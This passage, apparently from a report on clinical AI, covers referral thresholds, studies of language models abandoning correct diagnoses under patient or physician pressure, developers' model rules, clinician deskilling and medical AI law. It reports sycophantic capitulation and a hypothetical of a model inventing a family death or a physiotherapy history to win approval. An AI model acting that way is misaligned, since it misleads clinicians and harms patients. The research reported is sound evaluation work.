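A stricter referral rule leaves the system making fewer errors, but avoiding each additional error takes more needless referrals. Referring the 90% cases removes ten errors and adds 90 needless referrals. Referring the 95% cases as well removes another ten errors and adds another 190 needless referrals.

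Under the earlier formula, a case should go to a person when its chance of error exceeds *c*/(*d·h*). If a referral costs $30, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and an error does $500 of harm, the threshold is 30/(0.8 × 500), or 7.5%, so the system should escalate every case at 90% confidence or less. If an error does $5,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.75%, and even cases at 99% confidence should go to a person. Somebody is then approving every case, so the task belongs at level 2.

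This works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. If the system were overconfident and labelled its 90% cases as 95%, the $500 rule would leave those cases with the system, and it would act on 26 errors instead of 16. Calibration alone isn't enough. A system that gave all 1,000 cases a 93.6% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, because it is right in 936 of them, but under the same rule it would escalate none and act on all 64 errors. A hospital therefore has to check both that the scores are right on average and that doubtful cases get lower scores.

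### Resisting a mistaken suggestion

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Training a system to stick to its answers wouldn't fix this, because a doctor who disagrees may have felt a lump that the record doesn't mention. The system should change its answer when it learns of the lump, but not when the doctor only repeats an opinion.

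Zuo and colleagues tested six older models on 1,273 exam cases. Each simulated patient gave either a balanced account or one that favoured a wrong diagnosis, with the contrary facts still present but played down. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 8.5 for GPT-4o and by 39.0 for GPT-3.5, which ended up at 25%, no better than guessing among four options. If the models' errors had been random, about a third would have matched the patient's preferred diagnosis. The actual share ranged from 46.7% to 81.0%.

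Instructions to the models helped only slightly. Telling them to watch for bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped most reliably, adding 2.5 to 5.5 points.

The researchers also had one model talk to the patient and a second, o1-mini, read the transcript and make the diagnosis. This raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the six models and lowered it by 1.0 point for GPT-4o. They credit the separation of conversation from diagnosis, but a simpler explanation is that o1-mini was better at diagnosis. When o1-mini handled the whole consultation, it scored 85.1% with biased patients, while the two-model systems scored between 63.7% and 75.5%. Separation may still make sense if the stronger model is too slow or expensive to conduct the interview, but the study doesn't show that separation itself makes a diagnosis more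 accurate.

Because Zuo's biased patients also told their stories differently, some of the lost accuracy may come from a misleading history. Manoranjan and colleagues removed this problem by keeping the medical facts the same. Across 1,391 cases, the patient described the symptoms once, then spent three more messages pressing a belief without adding any clinical information. The nine models adopted a wrong belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right answer. Gemma-3-27B accepted made-up diseases in half of its conversations. MedGemma, the same model with medical training, did so in 26.2%.

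Even when the patient suggested no disease, mild disagreement changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't reduce accuracy. But on the exam cases, every model became less accurate, by 11.3 to 31.9 points when the patient proposed a close alternative.

Doctors can have the same effect. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials of users making false medical claims to five open-weight models. The models abandoned a correct answer in 9.0% of challenges from users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% of challenges from laypeople. Even with the verified answer in their instructions, they did so in 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without it. These rates are much lower than in Manoranjan's study, perhaps because users made only one challenge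 and most of the questions had answers in standard references. The rates varied more between questions than between models, so a hospital can't rely on a model's average rate.

Deference to physicians is a particular problem in a tool meant to give a second opinion. If a doctor says she suspects pneumonia and the tool agrees, she may take this as independent confirmation when the tool is partly repeating her view. The software can prevent this by recording the model's diagnosis before the model sees hers. If the model later changes its answer, the screen should show both answers and the new fact that justified the change. If there was no new fact, the doctor will know that the agreement is weak evidence for her diagnosis.

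### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Many medical tools run on general-purpose models, whose developers publish rules for how the models should behave. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, but less so if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. A doctor who wants a letter typed and a trainee who wants to learn diagnosis should therefore get different kinds of help. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses to benefit users, not to keep them on its products when that doesn't benefit them.

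Anthropic's test of whether a person would endorse their reliance on AI on reflection works less well for cognitive surrender in a clinic, because the harm falls on patients rather than on the clinician using the AI. A tired doctor might, on reflection, still be glad to sign drafts unread, but her patients wouldn't be. Claude's constitution also includes a rule to consider the wellbeing of third parties, which is more relevant here.

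OpenAI is more explicit about independent thinking. Under its new rules, models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model may point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision, according to the document as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to voice its concerns when it disagrees and to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives.

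OpenAI (2025) cited wrong medication doses as an example of an error that models could make less harmful by expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. It also asked for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. The October 2026 version adds guidance on supporting human oversight, but makes the control of side effects a default that users can explicitly override. thezvi reports that it was previously a rule nobody could override, though the practical difference may be small. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a new example in which a model is told to get an airline fee cancelled by any means. When the model learns that only bereaved travellers qualify, it must admit failure instead of inventing a death in the family. Likewise, a system seeking insurance approval for a knee operation should not claim that the patient had physiotherapy if they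 did not.

Anthropic puts human oversight first. Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, even when it is confident that it is right. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But Anthropic warns that too much caution also does harm, which is consistent with the many needless referrals in the table.

These documents describe how the developers intend their models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs may not always match it, and OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The constitution doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, and companies that build products on either developer's models can change some of the defaults. A hospital therefore needs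 to know what instructions its vendor has added.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested a model from each company, and both were among the best at resisting a patient's mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations. When the patient proposed a close alternative, Claude adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT 15.7%. But they changed their leading diagnosis more often, in 29.5% and 41.5% of those conversations respectively. Both also lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam cases.

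Those results are for free versions with extended reasoning switched off, and OpenAI trained its model before it published the October rules. Reasoning may help, since o1-mini's score fell by only 2.1 points with Zuo's biased patients, but the model that gave in most often in Ping's trials, at 14.1% of challenges, was also a reasoning model. A hospital can run a similar test on the product it uses. Its clinicians would make wrong suggestions to the system on cases with known answers, withhold a fact it needs, and count how often it gives in or proceeds without the missing fact.

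## Keeping reviewing clinicians attentive and skilled

Even when an AI system flags its uncertain answers, a clinician still has to review them. That clinician needs to stay attentive and, years later, still be able to do the task without AI. An experienced radiologist may lose concentration after many normal scans, while a trainee may read every AI draft closely but not know enough to spot its errors.

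Clinicians can find it harder to stay alert as AI improves. AHRQ warns that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it is highly reliable, and that clinicians who rarely see an error may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own. If the family doctor has to type "suspected pneumonia" before her tool shows its diagnosis, she must think about the case herself, and she can see at once whether the two diagnoses differ.

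The evidence from clinicians is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were not clearly more accurate. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers.

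*From Tool to Teammate* also compared the two orders. Clinicians who gave their own assessment first scored 82% on average, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and recording one's own view first matters most when the advice is bad, since seeing good advice early does little harm.

The method may do more for skill than for immediate accuracy. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which students had to produce ideas before consulting a chatbot. These students did no better at first, but they gained the most on a later task without AI.

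A quicker version shows the AI's conclusion only when it differs from the clinician's. Clinicians may then take the absence of a comment as confirmation, much as the British breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had flagged nothing. For visit notes, having doctors write their own version first would defeat the purpose of a scribe. They could instead type the drug and dose they prescribed before opening the draft, which takes seconds and would catch one of the most dangerous kinds of error.

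### Prompts that force a reason

The best evidence that requiring clinicians to give a reason changes their decisions comes from a trial that didn't involve AI. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker and colleagues studied 248 clinicians at 47 American practices. Some were prompted to type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics don't treat. Over 18 months, the share of visits for such illnesses that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in this group. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the prompt accounts for about seven percentage points of the drop. The effect partly wore off after the prompts stopped, and the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% within a year.

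Prescribing software often asks for a reason only when a clinician overrides its advice, which makes accepting the easier choice. To discourage cognitive surrender, a system should sometimes ask for a reason to accept, such as the chart entry that supports the dose. The clinician has to find that entry themselves, because if the AI fills in the reason or a menu offers a plausible one, they can answer with a click and without checking the chart.

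Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this kind of friction in an experiment published in October 2026. The participants were 297 online workers in the United States, not clinicians, and each wrote two business briefs with an AI. During the first, about half had to specify the goal, reader and structure before the AI would write a draft. Their briefs were slightly better (by 0.29 standard deviations) but took an average of 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4. They also reported a higher workload (4.7 against 4.0 on a ten-point scale) and rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale.

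Nobody had the prompts on the second brief, but the people who had used them before still did better, by 0.21 standard deviations, and took no longer than the others. Three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, although only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey. If clinicians responded the same way, a hospital could use demanding prompts during training and fewer afterwards. But the experiment tested how well people planned a document, and a clinician who plans well could still overlook a wrong dose in the finished draft.

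In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making 199 online participants think before accepting an AI's advice about food. Participants least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so a hospital that chose such prompts by staff satisfaction would probably pick the least effective ones. Annoyance is a poor reason to drop a prompt, but it does affect whether people keep using it properly. It makes more sense to use a few demanding prompts where the stakes are high, such as for chemotherapy doses, and none for bookings.

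### Feedback and planted errors

Feedback can show reviewers how often they miss errors or how much of the work they are handing over. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind in an experiment with 704 British adults, again not clinicians, who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. During practice, most could ask a chatbot for a hint or the full answer. After each problem, some of them saw a short description of how much of the work they had given to the chatbot and what that meant for their own practice.

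People who got this feedback requested the full answer to 13% of the problems, compared with 18% for people who had the chatbot alone (odds ratio 0.47). They also scored 67% on the test instead of 62% (odds ratio about 1.5). Both results were only just statistically significant in one-sided tests, and the 95% confidence intervals are compatible with no effect. The feedback seemed to work mainly by breaking the habit of requesting answers. After requesting one full answer, people requested the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without.

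Maier and colleagues also tried awarding fewer points to people who relied more on the chatbot, and found no evidence that this reduced requests for full answers or raised test scores. This suggests that feedback may have accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's incentives experiment, which combined feedback with payment. The inference is only tentative, because people value points less than money and the two studies used different kinds of feedback.

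Clinicians respond to feedback too. In another part of Meeker's trial, a monthly email comparing clinicians' antibiotic prescribing with that of their best-performing peers lowered inappropriate prescribing by about five percentage points. But a doctor who signs a note containing an error may never learn about it, because the patient sees somebody else or the error does no visible harm. The planted errors that a hospital uses to measure the catch rate can also give doctors feedback, if the software shows each doctor what she missed as soon as she signs.

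Airports have long inserted pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and told the screener afterwards. In medicine, planted cases have also shown that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans and colleagues added breast cancer cases to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where half of the cases were cancers.

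So a test full of errors will make reviewers look better than they are. Planting an error in one draft out of a hundred gives a more accurate estimate, but errors remain almost as rare, so this may do little to keep reviewers alert unless the feedback helps. The planted errors should include omissions and subtle mistakes because, as the message drafts suggested, a reviewer may reliably notice a wrong name and still miss that advice to seek urgent care is absent.

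### Limits on how much one person reviews

None of these methods can help a reviewer who doesn't have time to read. If checking a treatment plan properly takes two minutes and a doctor has an hour a day for it, she can check 30 plans. If the clinic sends her 120, it leaves her 30 seconds for each, even if its policy requires careful review.

Decades ago, after reports that American laboratories were rushing through cervical smears, the federal government barred technicians from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. It also required laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the slides that technicians called negative. The limit of 100 is a maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. A hospital could apply all three rules to clinicians' reviews of AI drafts, with a lower maximum for complex cases.

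The main purpose of a daily limit is to guarantee enough time per case, and each hospital can find out how much is enough by comparing catch rates at different volumes. Frequent breaks are a separate measure, and the evidence for them is weaker than one might expect. In a British trial covering about 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no sign that radiologists detected fewer cancers as they worked through a batch of mammograms. However, the typical batch covered only 35 women, and the radiologists were looking at images rather than approving an AI's conclusions.

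### How to detect surrender at work

Asking people how carefully they review is unlikely to reveal much. In Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, American adults did simple tasks with or without a chatbot. Those using the chatbot took almost a minute longer than other participants had predicted, and on easy tasks they were no faster than people working alone, yet they reported less effort. Work that feels quick and easy may be slow and poorly done, so a hospital needs records of what reviewers did.

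A very short review time shows that a doctor didn't read a note carefully, but a longer one doesn't prove that she did. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 400-word note takes roughly 100 seconds. A doctor who signs it after five seconds hasn't read it, although one who takes 30 seconds may have checked the parts that matter. A long review time may only mean that the doctor was interrupted. It is more useful to compare the same doctor's review times across cases and times of day. If she spends as long on a simple case as on a complicated one, or a third as long at 5 p.m. as at 10 a.m., somebody should check a sample of the notes she signed.

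The override rate, meaning the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject or correct, is easier to misread. In the symbols used earlier, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, it is:

*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

A low rate can therefore come from a good AI or from reviewers who accept everything. The table uses invented figures.

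| | AI error rate | Catch rate | Correct outputs changed | Override rate | Errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 0.5% | 80% | 0% | 0.4% | 10 |
| Weaker AI, reviewers who surrender | 2% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% | 160 |
| Weaker AI, careful reviewers | 2% | 80% | 0% | 1.6% | 40 |
| Weaker AI, reviewers who reject one case in 20 at random | 2% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 190 |

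Two hospitals could both report an override rate of 0.4% while one left 16 times as many errors as the other. A high rate isn't evidence of careful review either, since the reviewers in the table who reject cases at random have the highest rate and leave the most errors. A manager who demanded more overrides might well get random rejections. A sudden fall in the rate is still worth investigating if the AI hasn't changed.

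Planted errors measure a doctor's catch rate directly, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a doctor catches eight errors out of ten, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If she catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. A doctor who signs 100 drafts a week, one of them with a planted error, would take about a year to reach 50. A department of ten such doctors would reach 50 in five weeks, so the hospital can judge the department long before it should judge any individual doctor. Doctors who expect planted errors may also start to change correct drafts.

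### Does AI erode clinicians' skill?

The most cited evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some procedures without it, and the researchers compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Sánchez reports. If lost skill caused the drop, the doctors missed a growth they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients.

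The study was observational, so other things may have changed too. Nobody assigned patients at random to have a colonoscopy with or without AI, and doctors may have used the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The detection rate in the procedures with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months before. Either a loss of skill had cancelled out the AI's help, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

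A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
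|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from the first phase to the last. That doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also didn't count polyps under five millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

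The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to point something out. A doctor with that habit could lose it after a few weeks of working without AI.

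This would be good news for doctors who stop using AI, but few hospitals plan to withdraw it. Most will have AI available on most days but not all, as in the Polish case. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, described in Pedersen's paper, examined a similar situation and found that detection without AI held steady. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

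### Trainees who learn with AI

Some doctors lose skills they once had, whereas in never-skilling, a trainee never acquires a skill because AI did the task throughout training. In mis-skilling, a trainee learns the AI's mistakes as though they were correct. For example, a trainee who lets a tool read every electrocardiogram may never learn to read one, and a trainee who studies the tool's readings may learn to call a harmless rhythm dangerous because the tool always labels it that way.

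Mis-skilling has some experimental support. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made a consistent error. The volunteers kept making the same error when they later worked without the AI. Most of them were not clinicians, and none had a teacher to correct them.

The evidence on never-skilling varies with what the AI does for the learner. Maier's paper describes a study in which high school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice and worse in the exam. In Maier's own experiment, where people had to ask explicitly for a full answer, access to the chatbot didn't significantly lower test scores (62% against 65%). But people who asked for more answers did worse on the test, regardless of condition. Weaker students may ask more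 often, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the lower scores.

Colonoscopy trainees may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better without it than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, but the result is plausible. An AI that draws a box around a polyp shows trainees what polyps look like, and they still have to steer the scope, look and decide. A chatbot that writes the whole list of diagnoses leaves trainees much less to practise.

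Young doctors already rely heavily on AI. An October 2026 *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, covered 271 million queries from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Physicians within ten years of graduation made 61.8% of physicians' queries, while those with at least 20 years' experience made 16.5%. This is partly because more young doctors use the platform, but clinicians with under ten years in practice also asked about 45% more questions per user each month than those with 20 or more (43.4 against 29.9).

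Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that just over half of doctors' queries to AI concerned clinical decisions. Many were outside the doctor's own field, including about 70% of surgeons' queries. It makes sense for doctors to look things up outside their field, but they are also least able to notice a wrong answer there.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's data and employs three of its authors. This matters little for a count of queries, and the study doesn't measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. It also doesn't show whether young doctors are surrendering their judgment to AI. A resident who asks 40 questions a month may be learning faster than earlier generations did from textbooks. According to a French-language blog post, *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial published with the study raises the question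 of whether AI summaries strengthen learning or bypass the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) of 1,692 physicians, 88% were at least mildly concerned that AI would cause a loss of skills. Some 70% were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents and 40% about their colleagues, but only 28% about their own skills. They can't all be safer than their colleagues, so some are probably too confident. Physicians with under ten years in practice worried about their own skills more often (35%) than those with over 30 years (21%).

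The survey measures opinions, so it can't show whether anyone has lost a skill. According to its summary, over 80% of physicians use AI at work, but that figure includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. The share who reported using at least one tool was 72%.

### Which skills can safely lapse

Medicine has dropped many skills without harm. Technicians once counted blood cells by eye under a microscope, which was slow and imprecise. Machines began taking over in the 1950s, and few doctors today could do a count by hand or would want to. One could argue from such cases that worrying about deskilling is nostalgia, and that clinicians' time is better spent on patients than on the old tasks.

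The argument is sound for cell counting, but for reasons that don't apply to every task. A laboratory checks its counter with control samples whose cell counts it already knows, so it can find a fault without anyone counting by hand. If the counter breaks, the laboratory can usually send samples elsewhere. When the machine flags an unusual sample, a trained technician still looks at it under a microscope, so specialists have kept the skill.

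This suggests a test for which skills staff need to keep. If nobody in the hospital could do a task without AI, could the hospital still detect the AI's errors, and could patients safely wait if the AI stopped working? If both answers are yes, most staff can let the skill lapse. If either is no, the people who review the AI's work or take over when it fails have to keep the skill.

| Skill | Could the hospital detect the AI's errors without it? | Could patients wait? | Who should keep it |
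|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blood cells | Yes, with control samples | Usually | A few laboratory staff |
| Remembering drug interactions | Yes, with a reference database | Usually, until a pharmacist checks | Pharmacists; other staff need only the urgent ones |
| Finding polyps | No, a missed polyp leaves no trace | Usually, by postponing the procedure | Everyone who performs colonoscopies |
| Adjusting insulin | Only after the patient's blood sugar changes | No | Doctors and nurses who treat diabetes |
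| Recognising a dangerous heart rhythm | No, not in time to help | No | All emergency and ward staff |
| Taking a history | No, only the patient knows what the AI failed to ask | No | Every clinician |

Trainees may need some skills that experienced doctors can drop. Working out a list of possible diagnoses without AI teaches students which findings separate one disease from another, and they will need that knowledge to judge an AI's list. A medical school should consider what else a task teaches before it lets students delegate the task to AI.

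### Practising without AI and planning for outages

Skills on the "keep" list need regular use. Pilots' manual flying skills can also weaken when they rely on autopilot, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. A hospital could run one colonoscopy list a week without AI, or have trainees do their first hundred procedures of each kind without it.

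If the AI helps, though, patients on the unaided list get slightly worse care so that future patients will get better care. Doctors can avoid this by practising on recorded procedures or old scans with known results. Where the AI reads a still image, they can also record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that they practise on every case and the patient still gets the benefit of both. That practice makes recording an answer first worthwhile even if it does little to improve accuracy on the day.

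These unaided answers also show whether skill is declining, provided the hospital collects enough of them. Reliably detecting a fall like the Polish one would take about 820 procedures before and 820 after. A doctor who does 100 unaided colonoscopies a year can't produce a useful figure alone, but a department can. For rarer tasks, a yearly test on a fixed set of difficult cases would be more practical.

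Hospitals already keep paper forms and printed medication lists for computer failures, which sometimes last a long time. In May 2024, a ransomware attack forced Ascension, which ran about 140 American hospitals, to work without its electronic records for weeks. An AI outage needs its own plan, because staff who can manage without electronic records may still struggle without the AI. The plan should list which tasks stop, which continue by hand and who does them, and it should allow more time for the manual work. Patients whose insulin doses come from a level 4 system need to know in advance whom to call and what dose to take if no instruction arrives.

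The hospital should rehearse the plan on an ordinary working day, with extra staff, and measure how many patients it can treat and how many errors it makes. A department that can't get through a morning without its AI also can't switch the AI off when it starts making mistakes. Such mistakes may be a more common reason to need the plan than an outage. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning system already in use that outside researchers tested and found only slightly better than chance at telling patients with sepsis from others.

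## Law and responsibility for errors

When an AI error injures a patient, the patient's legal options depend partly on whether the AI advised a clinician or acted by itself. If it only advised, the clinician made the decision, and the patient knows whom to sue. If it acted by itself, several companies and people may share responsibility, and courts have decided few such cases.

### Advice and action under US law

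The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains the four conditions for the exemption.

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
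3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The output should also identify missing or unusual patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the information. The FDA therefore doesn't intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary test results, but it does regulate one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The FDA hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical, according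 to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The family doctor's drug-interaction list is the kind of software the guidance exempts. The tool that drafts her treatment plans would probably escape regulation too, since the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules against a similar tool that drafts plans for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. She checked the list carefully and signed the afternoon plan unread, but her behaviour doesn't affect the software's legal status. The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. A product that clearly explains every recommendation can stay exempt even if no clinician ever opens an explanation.

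It makes sense that the exemption doesn't depend on how clinicians behave, because otherwise the same software could be a regulated device in one hospital and not in the next. But as a result, exempt software can reach a clinic without any regulator having measured how many of its errors clinicians catch.

The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. But a doctor who has an hour to approve 120 routine plans also lacks time to review them, even though none of the decisions is urgent. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the fourth condition. These tests would be much more informative if they included planted errors and a realistic workload.

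In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a different approach to generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid that combines what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, with the consequences of a wrong output. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), telling a patient how to adjust their insulin would rank as high-risk even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make the advice less directive. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a product's performance with that of a median clinician. None of this is policy yet, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which AI functions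 count as devices.

### The duty of human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires hospitals using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

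Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The Act also does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or limit how many cases one person may review. The hospital's duty to support its reviewers could be more useful, because a hospital that allowed 30 seconds per treatment plan would struggle to argue that it had met that duty.

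Neither duty applies yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the deadline for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It postponed the deadline for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Commission has proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the requirements for those products may change before they take effect.

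### What Utah waives

Utah, like other states, prohibits people from practising medicine without a licence. Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2024) lets the state grant companies temporary relief from rules like this one. In the agreement that Doctronic signed in October 2025, the state promised not to take action against the company for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals, but it did not give the AI a licence.

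The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also agreed that the state won't discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the "named prescriber" on the AI's renewals and who has no direct contact with the patient. It also exempted the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

The agreement doesn't affect patients' right to sue. Holland & Knight says the same of Utah's newer pilots, in which the state has given up only its own enforcement and hasn't changed the professional standard of care. Federal law also still applies, including the rule that certain drugs need a prescription from a licensed practitioner. That may be why the renewals carry a physician's name. If so, the solution is weak, because a physician who never saw the request has hardly prescribed the drug.

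The FDA's position is harder to pin down. Under its January guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although the agency doesn't enforce its rules against every such product. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine, which states oversee, and they wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot because it considered the matter outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reports. In July, a spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. (According to Innolitics, UpDoc converses with patients but follows a fixed protocol for its doses.)

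Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, said that the state acts within its own authority and leaves the FDA to determine its own role. As a result, Utah waived its licensing rules for Doctronic without any public sign that a federal regulator had assessed the system.

### Proposals to license AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing generative AI much as doctors and nurses are licensed. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* explains that an AI would pass the equivalent of national board examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" at an approved health system. Its licence would list the tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke its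 licence. Emanuel, who argues that AI should do some medical work alone, and two colleagues have endorsed the approach, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*.

The comparison with doctors works better for testing than for discipline. Suspending one doctor affects that doctor's patients, but suspending a widely used AI could interrupt treatment for millions of people at once, so a board might hesitate to do it even when it should. Licensing would also have to account for updates, because an updated system may behave differently from the version that passed the examination.

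Bressman and colleagues would divide liability according to the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or performed a high-risk task, and developers would become liable as it gained autonomy on lower-risk tasks. This makes sense where the clinician can actually supervise the AI. But it would also make her liable for high-risk errors she could not realistically have caught, while the developer that caused them might pay nothing.

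Two sets of bills would go further.

- The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval. It went to a House committee in January 2025 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.
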